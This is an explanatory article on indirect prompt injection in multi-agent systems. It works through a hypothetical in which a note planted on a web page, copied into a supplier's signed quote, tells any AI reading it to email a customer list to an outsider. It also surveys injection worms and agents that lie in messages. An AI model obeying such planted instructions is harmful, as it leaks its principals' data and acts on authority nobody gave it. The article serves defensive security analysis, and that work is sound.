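# Inspecting agent messages for injected instructions, and why transport encryption does not stop them

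## Agents, their messages and injected instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow an instruction that neither its user nor its operator gave. When models only answered questions, a successful injection produced a bad answer. Now that developers connect models to mailboxes, databases and web browsers, an injection can also make a model send an email or leak a file.

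An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task. Without tools, according to Granados (2026) in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model suggests a list of steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email by hand. In an agent, an ordinary program around the model does this work. The program gives the model some text, and the model writes a request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final answer.

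The model's context window is the text it takes in on each run, which has a fixed maximum length. Partway through a task, the window usually holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the results of earlier tool calls and any messages from other agents. These all appear in a single sequence of text, although the people behind them have very different rights to direct the agent. The operator configured the agent and the user gave it the job, but anybody could have written a web page that it fetched.

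### The quote

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a purchasing agent that can message suppliers' agents, look things up in the company's records (including the customer list) and send email. The company needs 200 desk lamps, so the purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote. The supplier's agent finds a product note on a web page about the lamp and copies it into the quote. Somebody has planted an instruction in that note telling any AI system that reads it to email its customer list to an outside address.

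The supplier is honest and does not know about this. Its agent has no email tool, so the instruction has no effect there, and the agent passes it on with the price.

The arrangement is ordinary apart from the planted instruction. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a shop where one agent checks stock levels in a database and another then places orders with outside suppliers' agents. The shop uses one protocol between agents and their tools and another between agents, and the lamp quote passes through both.

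### From a tool to an agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting models to tools and data. In its announcement of the July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project put monthly downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion, though this doesn't measure how many agents are running.

In MCP a server offers tools, and a client, the program around the model, calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, defines two requests that matter here. With `tools/list` the client fetches the name, description and expected inputs of every tool. With `tools/call` it runs one. When the supplier's agent calls a tool that reads web pages, the answer looks like this:

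```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Desk lamp DL-4, brass. [the product note]"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Nearly every field has a narrow set of legal values. For example, `isError` can only be true or false. But the inner `text` field accepts any string, and the client passes that string to the model.

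Free text also reaches the model by two less obvious routes, tool descriptions and error messages. The model receives a tool's description before the agent has called anything, and the specification relies on this. It advises a developer whose tool creates shopping baskets to put the basket's expiry time in the description, so that the model can see it. A failed call returns `isError` as true with an explanation, for example that a departure date must be in the future. Clients should pass this explanation to the model so that it can correct the date and try again. Because the designers want the model to act on this text from a tool, a rule that it ignore anything in a tool result that reads like guidance would break normal use.

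Developers can limit where instructions can be hidden in a server's results. A server may publish an output schema, which describes the shape its results must have, and a client can check results against it. If the schema requires the price to be a number, nobody can hide a sentence there. A product note has to be a string, though, and a string containing an instruction is still valid. The specification also requires servers to sanitise their outputs. Programmers often do this by stripping dangerous characters from text, but that doesn't remove an instruction written in plain English, which contains none.

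Trusting the server does not prevent injection either. The page-reading tool in the example works correctly when it returns exactly what the page contains, including any injected instructions.

### From an agent to another agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is the corresponding format for traffic between agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) took it on as a project that June. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, says version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong at the field level.

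The purchasing agent opens with a message whose text asks for a price on 200 lamps. Under the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the supplier's agent should return its result as an "artifact", the protocol's term for the output of a task:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7",
    "contextId": "ctx-3",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
    "artifacts": [{
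      "artifactId": "quote-1",
      "name": "Quote",
      "parts": [
        {"text": "200 lamps at 18 euros each. [the product note]"}
      ]
    }]
  }
}
```

The free text is in `parts`. Each part holds exactly one of four things: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. A part can also carry metadata, but the format has no required field for where a piece of text came from. So the price the supplier's agent worked out and the note a stranger wrote arrive as a single string under the supplier's name.

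The purchasing agent cannot see what produced that string, because A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. As Ghumare puts it, you do not get its tools, memory, model or internal plan. That is sensible between companies that do not want to expose their systems to each other, but it also hides the web page from the buyer.

It is easy to read too much into two of the format's labels. Each message has a `role`, and the purchasing agent's request has the role `ROLE_USER`, which means only that the client sent it to the server. A human may never have seen it. The specification also separates messages, used for communication, from artifacts, used for output. Software can rely on that separation to file a quote in the right place. But both consist of the same parts with the same `text` field, so once the client has copied the text into a context window, the separation remains only to the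 extent that the client marks it and the model follows the marking.

A2A's counterpart to the tool description is the Agent Card, a file that every agent publishes to list its skills, with free-text descriptions and sample requests. Ghumare notes that a routing agent reads these skills to decide which agent gets a job. Text from a stranger can therefore reach a model before the two agents exchange any messages.

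### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct when the person using the model types it. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, as the product note does.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The early attacks were direct, meaning that the attacker was also the user, which limited the harm to others. Perez and colleagues, for example, wrote inputs that diverted GPT-3 from the task its developer had set or made it reveal the developer's hidden instructions.

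Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once an application fetches text by itself, an attacker needs no access to the application and only has to leave the text where the application will find it. They demonstrated this on code-completion tools, their own test applications and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. In one case, the assistant in the Microsoft Edge sidebar read the page the user had open and was steered by instructions there that the user could not see.

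Their paper classifies the ways to deliver such text. An attacker can post it and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick a user into pasting it. A short first instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The lamp note is a posted text, with one extra step between the page and the victim. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw that an injection could spread as a worm, with an email assistant reading an infected message and then sending the infection to others. The supplier's agent can pass the note along without being taken over in this way, because its job is to copy product information.

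These demonstrations showed that the attack works on real products, but they are qualitative, and the systems in them are more than three years old. Finding out how often it works on a current agent requires measurement.

### Why the model has no boundary to enforce

Security engineers had already seen a similar problem in SQL injection. SQL is a language for writing database commands. If a website builds a command by pasting in a visitor's input, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into a form and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

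David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that this cure has no equivalent for language models. He is the Centre's technical director for platforms research. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The SQL cure works because a database engine handles commands and data in different ways, so a developer can state which is which and the engine can enforce it.
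2. A language model performs one operation on everything in its prompt. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far.
3. Inside the model there is therefore no separate treatment of instructions and data for a cure to enforce.
4. So it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that developers can mitigate SQL injection.

His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The developer intends the CV to be treated as data, but if a candidate hides a request for approval in it, the model may treat that request as part of its instructions.

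Developers can train a model to rank its operator's instructions above anything in fetched text, or mark fetched text as data before the model sees it. David C lists both methods and accepts that they make an attack harder, but he denies that they amount to a boundary, because each imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. A trained preference can hold in most cases and fail in the next, whereas the protection from a parameterised query does not depend on how cleverly the attacker words the input.

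The argument does not prove that a solution is impossible. Step 2 describes current models and might not hold for a different design, and "never" is qualified by "may". Still, the error messages in MCP suggest that a reliable data label would leave part of the problem unsolved. An agent has to take some direction from the text it reads, such as a corrected date format or a note that an item comes only in boxes of ten. A label could show that the lamp note came from outside, but somebody would still have to decide which outside suggestions the agent may act on.

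David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be made to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Classical confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls models "inherently confusable". He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsidering whether to use a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. If developers ignore this, he expects a repeat of SQL injection, which was known in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches.

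### When the quote arrives

In the lamp example, the purchasing agent's context window now holds the operator's instructions, the request for 200 lamps, descriptions of the records and email tools, and the quote with its note. If the model follows the note, it requests two tool calls, one to fetch the customer list and another to email it to the outside address. Both calls are well formed and use tools the agent is allowed to use. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but at this company, as presumably at many others, the agent sends routine email unattended.

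The attack could still fail. The supplier's agent might have shortened the note and lost the instruction. The purchasing agent's model might ignore it. Or the company might run a detector, a component that labels each piece of incoming text as containing an injection or not, and hold the quote back. Five quantities describe how well such defences do:

- Recall is the share of real injections that the detector flags.
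- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really contain an injection.
- The base rate is the share of all messages that contain an injection.
- The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal.

Recall and the attack success rate are easy to confuse, but a missed attack lowers the detector's recall even if the attack fails. For example, if the detector passes the lamp quote as clean and the model doesn't follow the note, the detector has missed an attack, but the customer list stays where it was. Precision depends on the base rate of attacks as well as on the detector, so the same detector can have high precision on a test set half full of attacks and low precision on a company's ordinary mail, where attacks are rarer.

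## What transport encryption guarantees and where the guarantee ends

In the lamp example, the quote reached the purchasing agent over an encrypted connection, and the encryption worked. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address, encrypts the data two programs exchange, detects tampering in transit, and proves the server's identity to the client.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the Internet's protocols, published the current definition of TLS 1.3 in July 2026 as RFC 9846, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026). It is a minor, backward-compatible update to RFC 8446, which has the same title (Rescorla, 2018). Most guides still cite RFC 8446, but the protocol they describe has barely changed.

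TLS, as Rescorla specifies it, aims to provide a secure channel with three properties. The client can always authenticate the server (and the server can optionally authenticate the client), only these two endpoints can read the data, and nobody else can change the data undetected. Someone who wrote part of the text that the server sends is not an endpoint, and none of the three properties concerns that person.

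### A connection, step by step

The purchasing agent is the client and the supplier's agent is the server. The client first sends a ClientHello message, which contains a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and usually a "key share". The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its choice of cipher and its own key share. Each side combines its own secret with the other's share, and both compute the same key without sending it.

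The classic way to do this is Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both sides know a prime number p and a base g, which are public. The client picks a secret number a and the server picks a secret number b. Then:

- The client sends A = gᵃ mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p.
- The server sends B = gᵇ mod p.
- The client computes Bᵃ mod p and the server computes Aᵇ mod p. Both equal gᵃᵇ mod p.

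With p = 23, g = 5, a = 3 and b = 7, the client sends 10, the server sends 17, and both compute 14. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17, but needs a or b to compute 14. Anyone can find a or b by trial and error when the numbers are this small. At the sizes real connections use (often with elliptic curves in place of plain remainders), nobody has a practical way to find them on today's computers.

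This step keeps messages confidential from an attacker who only listens, but it doesn't verify who is at the other end. An attacker between the two agents could run one exchange with the client and another with the server, and read everything that passes through.

The certificate check closes that gap. The server sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name, such as supplier.example. Anybody can copy a certificate, so the server also signs the whole handshake so far, which only the holder of the matching private key can do. The client should check that it trusts the authority, that the certificate names the domain it meant to reach, and that the signature is valid. The signature covers the key shares, so it would be invalid if an attacker had replaced one.

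Each side then sends a Finished message, which contains a code computed with a secret key from a hash (a short fingerprint) of the handshake messages:

Transcript-Hash(M1, M2, ..., Mn) = Hash(M1 || M2 || ... || Mn)

The || sign concatenates messages. If somebody altered a message in transit, for instance to remove the stronger ciphers from the client's list, the two sides would compute different hashes and the connection would fail. So the handshake has integrity too, and each side can confirm that the other has the same keys.

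The client now knows that it shares a key with whoever holds the private key for supplier.example. This is no evidence that the supplier is honest, or that the supplier's agent composed the text it is about to send. Rescorla leaves it to the designers of each higher-level protocol to specify how to verify identities, so a client that accepts every certificate gets much less assurance from this step.

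After the handshake, each side cuts its data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and protects every record separately, using authenticated encryption. If k is the key, n a number that the sender never reuses with that key, h the record's header and P the plaintext, then:

- The sender computes C = Enc(k, n, h, P).
- The receiver computes Dec(k, n, h, C), which gives P if C and h are unchanged, and an error otherwise.

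The receiver closes the connection if there is an error. The number n depends on a counter, so an attacker also cannot repeat or reorder records within a connection. An observer can still see roughly how long the data is, unless the sender pads it.

The equation holds for every P. To the cipher, "200 lamps at 18 euros each" and an instruction to email the customer list are both strings of bytes, and it protects them equally well.

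One optional mode has weaker guarantees. A returning client can send "early data" before the new handshake is complete, encrypted with a key from an earlier connection. Rescorla warns that an attacker may be able to replay this data in another connection. If the purchasing agent sent an order for 200 lamps this way, and the supplier's server had no replay protection of its own, the supplier might receive the order twice.

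### What mutual TLS adds

In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the server also requests a certificate from the client, which sends one along with its own signature. The server thus verifies which private key the client holds before acting on a request.

Mutual TLS gives the purchasing agent no new information about the lamp quote, because the quote travels from server to client and ordinary TLS already authenticates the server. It does let the supplier verify that the request came from the purchasing company, which helps the supplier decide whether to offer a trade price. If the supplier's agent instead opened the connection to deliver the quote later, it would be the client, and the buyer could identify it by its certificate. In either direction, the certificate identifies the machine that sent the product note, but not the person who wrote it.

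### What MCP and A2A require

Both protocols leave encryption to the layer beneath them. Their specifications use "must" for rules every compliant program has to follow and "should" for rules a developer can break for a good reason.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) defines how a client reaches a remote tool server. It has a short list of security rules:

- Servers must check the `Origin` header of incoming connections, which names the website that a browser request came from. This blocks "DNS rebinding", a trick in which a hostile website gets a visitor's browser to talk to a server on the visitor's own machine.
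- Servers running locally should accept connections only from the same machine.
- Servers should authenticate all connections.

TLS is not on that list, although the example address on the page begins with https. The firm rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Authorization servers, which issue the tokens that let a client use a protected tool, must use HTTPS. The addresses they send users back to after login must also use HTTPS, unless those addresses are on the user's own machine. These rules matter because a thief with a stolen token can make requests that look legitimate. But authorization is optional in MCP, and an agent may not need a network connection to reach a tool that runs beside it as a local program.

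The same page has a section on confused deputies, the term that David C applied to language models. MCP's version is the classical one, in which a server that relays requests to another company's service can let an attacker with a stolen authorization code obtain a token without the user's consent. Asking the user to approve each new client fixes this. Whoever planted the lamp note needs no stolen code, because the purchasing agent already has permission to read the customer list and send email.

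A2A has been stricter about the channel from early on. An early version of its specification required HTTPS in production and recommended TLS 1.2 or later. According to *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary of version 1.0, HTTPS is still required, the recommended TLS version is now 1.3, and servers must authenticate every incoming request. Permitted methods include mutual TLS, API keys and login tokens. However, clients are only recommended to validate the server's certificate, even though *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a guide to deploying the protocol, says this check prevents man-in-the-middle attacks.

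A2A keeps the sender's identity outside the message. The client obtains credentials outside the protocol and sends them in an HTTP header (Red Hat, 2025). The `parts` that hold the quote contain no proof of who sent them, so once the receiving program copies the text elsewhere, the connection's evidence about the sender is lost unless the program records it.

A2A also limits what an authenticated caller may do. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, cites a rule in version 1.0 of the protocol that servers must check authorization on every operation. Under this rule, a rival firm with a valid login at the supplier cannot list the purchasing company's tasks and read its quotes. The purchasing company is still authorized to read its own quote, which contains the injection.

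MCP's specification addresses untrusted content in a few places. A tool may come with annotations, which are hints about its behaviour (for instance, that it only reads data). Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the history of this rule, describes it as a compromise that leaves each client to decide how much weight to give a hint. The rule covers what a server tells the client about its tools, but in the lamp example the page-reading tool is described accurately and the problem is in what it returns.

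The specification advises that clients "should" validate tool results before passing them to the model. In the previous revision, this advice is a single line that does not define a valid result (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the July revision's changes to sessions, headers, caching and login, none of which requires anyone to screen the text of a message. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators, but they were already responsible for screening messages.

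### Why TLS delivers the injection

The argument that TLS does not stop indirect injection is short:

1. TLS protects bytes between two endpoints, from the moment the sender encrypts them until the receiver decrypts them.
2. An indirect injection is in the text before the sender encrypts it.
3. The receiver decrypts the text and hands it to a model that may obey it.
4. So TLS delivers the injection, and its integrity check ensures that the injection arrives unaltered.

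The planted note in the lamp example crosses four connections, if the page-reading tool and the buyer's model both run on other companies' machines:

| Connection | Server that TLS authenticates | Where the instruction is |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fetches the product page | The website | In the page |
| The supplier's agent calls the tool | The tool's server | In the tool result |
| The purchasing agent asks for a quote | The supplier's agent | In the quote |
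| The purchasing agent's program runs its model | The model's provider | In the context window |

Every certificate is valid and every record passes its integrity check. Each connection has its own keys, and between connections the text sits unencrypted in a program's memory, because the program has to read it to use it. The third certificate correctly proves that the supplier's agent sent the quote, but nothing in that connection shows that a paragraph of the quote came from a web page two connections earlier. If the purchasing agent obeys the note, it sends the customer list to a mail server over a fifth connection, and TLS can protect that transfer from eavesdroppers as well.

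TLS prevents some injection. If an agent's tool fetched a product page over plain HTTP, anyone who controlled a router or Wi-Fi access point on the path could add an instruction to the page, or change the price, without touching the website. TLS blocks this, so only people who can get text into one of the endpoints can inject instructions, and they are a much smaller group.

The protection transport encryption gives depends on the certificate check. A client that skips the check will complete a handshake with an attacker in the middle, who can then decrypt the quote, insert a paragraph and encrypt it again for the client. The connection will still be encrypted, and the client will detect no integrity errors. Since the check is only a "should" in A2A, a buyer cannot infer from "A2A over HTTPS" that this attack is impossible.

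**Premise 2 and the closed network.** If a company lets only its own agents talk to each other, with mutual TLS on every connection, it keeps out other people's agents, but outside text can still get in. An agent that reads supplier emails, CVs, invoices or web pages brings that text into the network, and when it summarises the text for another agent, it sends the summary over a connection authenticated with a valid internal certificate. If the lamp company moved the page-reading tool in-house and never spoke to the supplier's agent again, the note would still arrive.

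The reply works for a network whose agents read nothing that an outsider can influence. Agents that exchange only temperature readings from the company's own sensors might qualify. But a purchasing agent would find it hard to qualify, because it is useful largely for reading what other companies write.

An injection doesn't have to be present before encryption. For example, an attacker could plant text in an agent's stored memory, and the program would add it to the context window after decryption. Premise 2 is false for this attack, but TLS doesn't stop it either, because it happens at an endpoint.

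Under premise 3, the model "may" obey the note, so it may also ignore it. The note also has to pass through ordinary software before it reaches the model. In MCP that software is the client, which can examine the text, remove part of it or refuse to pass it on. In some cases, a plain program could read only a numeric price field from the quote and discard the rest. The model would then never see the product note, but the purchasing agent would lose any useful information in it.

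So a defence against indirect injection has to mainly address premise 3. Stronger ciphers, shorter-lived keys and mutual TLS all improve the protection described in premise 1, but the conclusion would still hold however strong that protection became.

### What the network monitor can no longer see

Encryption also hides message contents from the defender. Many companies monitor their own networks for incoming attacks and outgoing confidential data. Without the keys, a monitor can detect that a machine connected to the supplier, when it connected and roughly how much data passed, but it cannot read the quote. A planted instruction makes a product note longer, but notes vary in length anyway, so size is not much of a clue. The monitor will also miss the customer list leaving in an encrypted email connection.

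MCP's new headers are of limited help here. The July revision requires clients to copy the method and, for a tool call, the tool's name from the body of a request into its HTTP headers, so that equipment along the route can direct and inspect requests without parsing the body. But HTTPS encrypts the headers together with the body, so a device has to decrypt the connection to read either. Even then, the headers would show that the supplier's agent had called a page-reading tool, but not what the page said.

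Turning encryption off would let the monitor read the quote, but it would also let everyone else on the network path read and rewrite it. The company can instead inspect the text at an endpoint or route the traffic through a gateway that decrypts it.

### Where standards bodies draw the line

Rescorla takes the attacker that TLS must withstand from RFC 3552, a 2003 guide to security analysis for Internet standards. This attacker has almost complete control of the network and can read, remove, change or forge anything on it. But the guide generally assumes that nobody has compromised the machines at either end.

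The lamp attack does not fit the classic threat model well. The attacker does not control the network and has not broken into the supplier's agent or the purchasing agent, which both run the software their owners installed. The attacker controls only a paragraph of text that one endpoint copied in good faith. A protocol can defend against everything in the classic threat model and still not stop this attack, so it seems unfair to call that a flaw in TLS.

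The IETF document *Agent Considerations* (Steele and Birkholz, 2025) proposes that specifications contain a section with that name. According to the abstract, the section would help AI agents generate code from the specifications. This has little to do with defending an agent against the messages it receives, although the title sounds like an attempt to extend the model to agents. The document was an individual submission, which anybody may make, and it expired in May 2026 with no revision after the first version. Citing it as the IETF's view of how agents change Internet security would be a mistake.

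A more relevant draft, *Taxonomy for Agentic AI Use Cases* (Schott and colleagues, July 2026), lists authentication, authorization, accountability, integrity, confidentiality and safety as separate headings under security and trust. TLS contributes to authentication, integrity and confidentiality. This draft could also change or lapse.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for agents in December 2025. Item ASI07 is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, describes the risk as a lack of "encryption, authentication, or semantic validation", where semantic validation means checking what a message says. Aikido, another vendor, names the same three needs. The "or" implies that a system with encryption and authentication can still be exposed if it lacks semantic validation. The shorter summary in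 TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* mentions unauthenticated or unprotected messages, and someone who read only that could reasonably think mutual TLS was the whole remedy.

OWASP (2025) illustrated ASI07 in its announcement of the list with spoofed messages that misdirected entire clusters of agents. Mutual TLS would help against such spoofing if the receiver also checked that the certificate belonged to the agent named as the sender. The lamp quote was not spoofed, and it fits ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", at least as well as ASI07. TechRepublic summarises ASI01 as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions. A company could encrypt and authenticate every message between its agents and still have to deal with goal hijacking.

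## Signed messages: a proven sender and untrusted content

TLS authenticates the supplier's agent only while the connection is open. If the purchasing agent later passes the quote to a finance agent, the finance agent has to trust the purchasing agent about where it came from. A digital signature solves this problem because the supplier attaches it to the quote itself, so anyone who receives the quote later can check it.

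### How a signature works

A signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. To sign a message m, it computes a hash H(m) and combines the hash with the private key. In RSA, one of the older methods, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a number d. Then, leaving out some padding that real systems add:

- The signer computes s = H(m)ᵈ mod n and sends m and s.
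- The receiver computes sᵉ mod n and accepts the message if the result equals H(m).

With n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and a hash of 5, the signature is 14, and 14³ mod 33 gives 5 again. If someone edits the message so that its hash becomes 6, the signature still gives 5 and the check fails. Making a new signature requires d, which anyone can work out when n is 33 but not when n has hundreds of digits.

TLS also uses a signature, but only in the handshake, and then protects the data with keys that both sides hold. The buyer could therefore have fabricated any record of the connection, so it doesn't prove to an outsider what the supplier offered. A signed quote does, since only the supplier has its private key. The signature also stays valid across several connections. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that a relay that decrypts the traffic can change a message,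 but a signature from the original sender would expose the change.

A signature covers exact bytes, but agents constantly rewrite text. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on one kind of agent software, describes how an agent may accept a message, summarise it and relay the summary to others. The supplier's signature will not match the summary. The purchasing agent can sign the summary itself, but that proves only that the purchasing agent wrote it.

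### Signed Agent Cards

A2A's signing rules cover the Agent Card, which lists an agent's address, skills and accepted login methods. A client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the server. According to *Card Signing*, in the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, someone who substitutes a false card can send the client's calls to another host or remove a login requirement. Ghumare describes a version called shadowing, in which the false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address.

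Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, which would change its hash. Version 1.0 therefore prescribes one form. Under the A2A Protocol specification, the publisher does the following:

1. It removes the `signatures` field, along with most fields that only contain default values.
2. It sorts the remaining fields by name and deletes unnecessary spaces.
3. It writes a header that names the algorithm and the key, and may include a link to the public key.
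4. It signs the header and the card together and puts the result in `signatures`.

The client repeats the first two steps on the card it received and checks the signature with the public key. Version 0.3 introduced the field, as Ghumare notes, and version 1.0 added the exact method.

Signing is still optional in version 1.0. A publisher "may" sign its card, and a client "should" verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In late 2025, the security company Semgrep warned in *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* that A2A supports card signing without enforcing it, which leaves room for spoofed cards. In AG2's toolkit, a developer has to turn on signing and verification separately.

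Verifying a signature also proves little unless the client already knows which keys or domains belong to the supplier. The publisher supplies the link to the public key, so an attacker who replaces the card can sign the replacement with a new key, link to that key, and pass the check. The specification allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys but doesn't require it. Ghumare says that even with the right key, the client still has to decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind it.

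He also warns that a card's free text can contain injections. A valid signature on such a card confirms only that the publisher released it in that form.

The card's signature does not cover the quotes that the agent sends afterwards. The supplier needs another way to sign those, such as RFC 9421, an Internet standard for signing HTTP messages. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) mentions another agent protocol, ANP, that signs its requests this way. The discussion below assumes that the supplier signs every quote by some such method.

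### Replay

Suppose the purchasing agent signs an order for 200 lamps in March, and somebody who kept a copy sends it to the supplier again in June. The signature is still valid because the message hasn't changed. TLS rejects repeated records within one connection, but the attacker can send the copy over a new one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for systems of agents, states that channel encryption does not prevent replay and recommends single-use tokens with a nonce (a number used once) and a short expiry.

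The usual remedy is to put the recipient's name, the time and a nonce inside the signed bytes. The receiver then runs these checks:

1. The signature is valid.
2. The message is addressed to this receiver.
3. The message is recent, say less than five minutes old.
4. The receiver has not seen the nonce before. It now stores it.

The time limit keeps the list of nonces short, because the receiver can delete a nonce once any message containing it would be rejected as too old. It also requires the sender's and receiver's clocks to roughly agree. A receiver that loses its list in a restart may accept a replayed message, and so may a second copy of the receiver that keeps its own list. Ghosh's protocol therefore requires the list to survive restarts and all copies to share it.

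Receivers also have to handle legitimate duplicate messages. A2A agents can report progress by calling an address the client gave them, and they may deliver the same notification twice. The specification advises clients to process notifications so that a duplicate has no further effect.

None of this affects the lamp note, which arrives once, on time and at the right address.

### Three questions about the quote

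It helps to separate three questions that a receiver might ask about a signed message. For the quote, the answers are:

| Question | Answer | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | The supplier's agent | The supplier's signature |
| Where did each part come from? | The price from the supplier, the note from a web page | A provenance record |
| May that source give orders? | The supplier may set its price. Neither source may tell the purchasing agent to send out customer data | The purchasing company's own rules |

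The supplier's agent signs its reply as usual, hashing the price and the product note together so that the signature covers both. The instruction planted in the note now carries the valid signature of a supplier the purchasing company trusts, although the person who wrote it never had the supplier's key. If the company treats any text with an approved supplier's valid signature as safe, signing makes the injection more effective.

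A provenance record says where a piece of text came from and which agents handled it. A2A has room for one. Its specification uses a citation extension as an example, in which an artifact comes with the titles, addresses and access dates of its sources. A more detailed record for the quote might look like this (the field names inside `metadata` are invented):

```json
"parts": [
  {
    "text": "200 lamps at 18 euros each.",
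    "metadata": {"origin": "supplier price list"}
  },
  {
    "text": "[the product note]",
    "metadata": {
      "origin": "public web page",
      "handledBy": ["page reader", "supplier's agent"]
    }
  }
]
```

This works if the supplier's agent copies the note word for word into a separate part. But a model often blends its sources into one paragraph. The program around the model can list the pages it put into the context window, but it can't easily tell which words of the output came from which page. The cautious solution is to list every source for the whole text, but then the price and the note have the same label again.

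Some designs record the source of an agent's authority instead. *HDP* (2026) proposes signed records that link an agent's final action to the human who authorised the task. Its threat model includes attackers who reuse a captured token in another session or insert invented steps into the chain. Such a record could show that a manager at the lamp company asked for 200 lamps. But if the purchasing agent then emailed out the customer list, the record could correctly trace that action to the same manager too, unless it also stated what she had allowed.

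### Evidence the agent cannot write

In the JSON above, the supplier's agent wrote its own provenance record. Signing the record proves only that the agent made those claims. Ghosh's starting point is that an agent that lies, or has obeyed an injection, can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. His protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), tries to fix this by taking both the keys and the record-keeping away from the agent:

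1. A separate service, the attesting signer, holds the keys and records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent cannot write to.
2. For important calls, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer directly.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches log records that support its claims, and the signer signs the whole message.
4. The receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. It never marks a claim as proven on the agent's own report alone.

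The log is a Merkle tree. The signer hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains, and signs that root. To show that one of n records is in the log, the agent needs to supply only about log₂ n hashes (20 for a million records), which the receiver uses to recompute the root.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. PCM accepted 10 of the lies, each of which cited a real event whose result no longer held, such as a software test that passed before somebody changed the code. Plain A2A accepted all 712, and Ghosh's models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Ghosh designed both PCM and the benchmark and built the models of the other protocols, so independent tests might find a smaller gap. They are unlikely to change the result for plain A2A, which has no step at which a receiver could reject a well-formed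 lie.

For the lamp quote, PCM could prove that the supplier's agent fetched the product page. But the agent did fetch it, and the note was on the page, so there is no false claim to detect.

PCM handles authority separately, through grants. A named person approves exact terms, for example refunds of up to $200 on one order for one hour, and any agent that passes the grant on can only narrow it. If the purchasing company required a grant for every outgoing email, the text of a quote could not create one. Ghosh states that a compromised agent can still request anything its grants allow, so a grant to "send email" with no named recipient would cover the attacker's address too.

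### The confused deputy

The purchasing agent is a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on an attacker's behalf. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file, but its users do not. A user asks the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The operating system identifies both the user and the compiler correctly, but it never checks whose authority the compiler is using for that write.

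Semgrep recommends solving this with capabilities. The user opens the output file herself and gives the compiler a handle that only allows writing to that file. She cannot open the billing file, so she cannot give the compiler a handle to it. Semgrep claims that nobody can confuse a deputy in a well-built capability system. That seems slightly too strong for agents, which need some standing authority to be useful. An agent with a handle for emailing only the supplier could still be persuaded to tell the supplier its maximum budget.

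The attacker uses the purchasing agent's access to the customer list. The supplier's agent is a deputy too, because the attacker uses its signature. The attacker cannot sign as the supplier, but can plant a note that the supplier's agent will copy and sign.

### How injections spread between agents

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested the worm-like spread that Greshake and colleagues had foreseen, using chains of agents that ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read a document, email or web page containing an injection that instructed each agent to do some harm and to copy the injection into its output. To steal data, the attack had to take over at least three agents: one that read the document, one that looked up records and one that wrote code to send them out.

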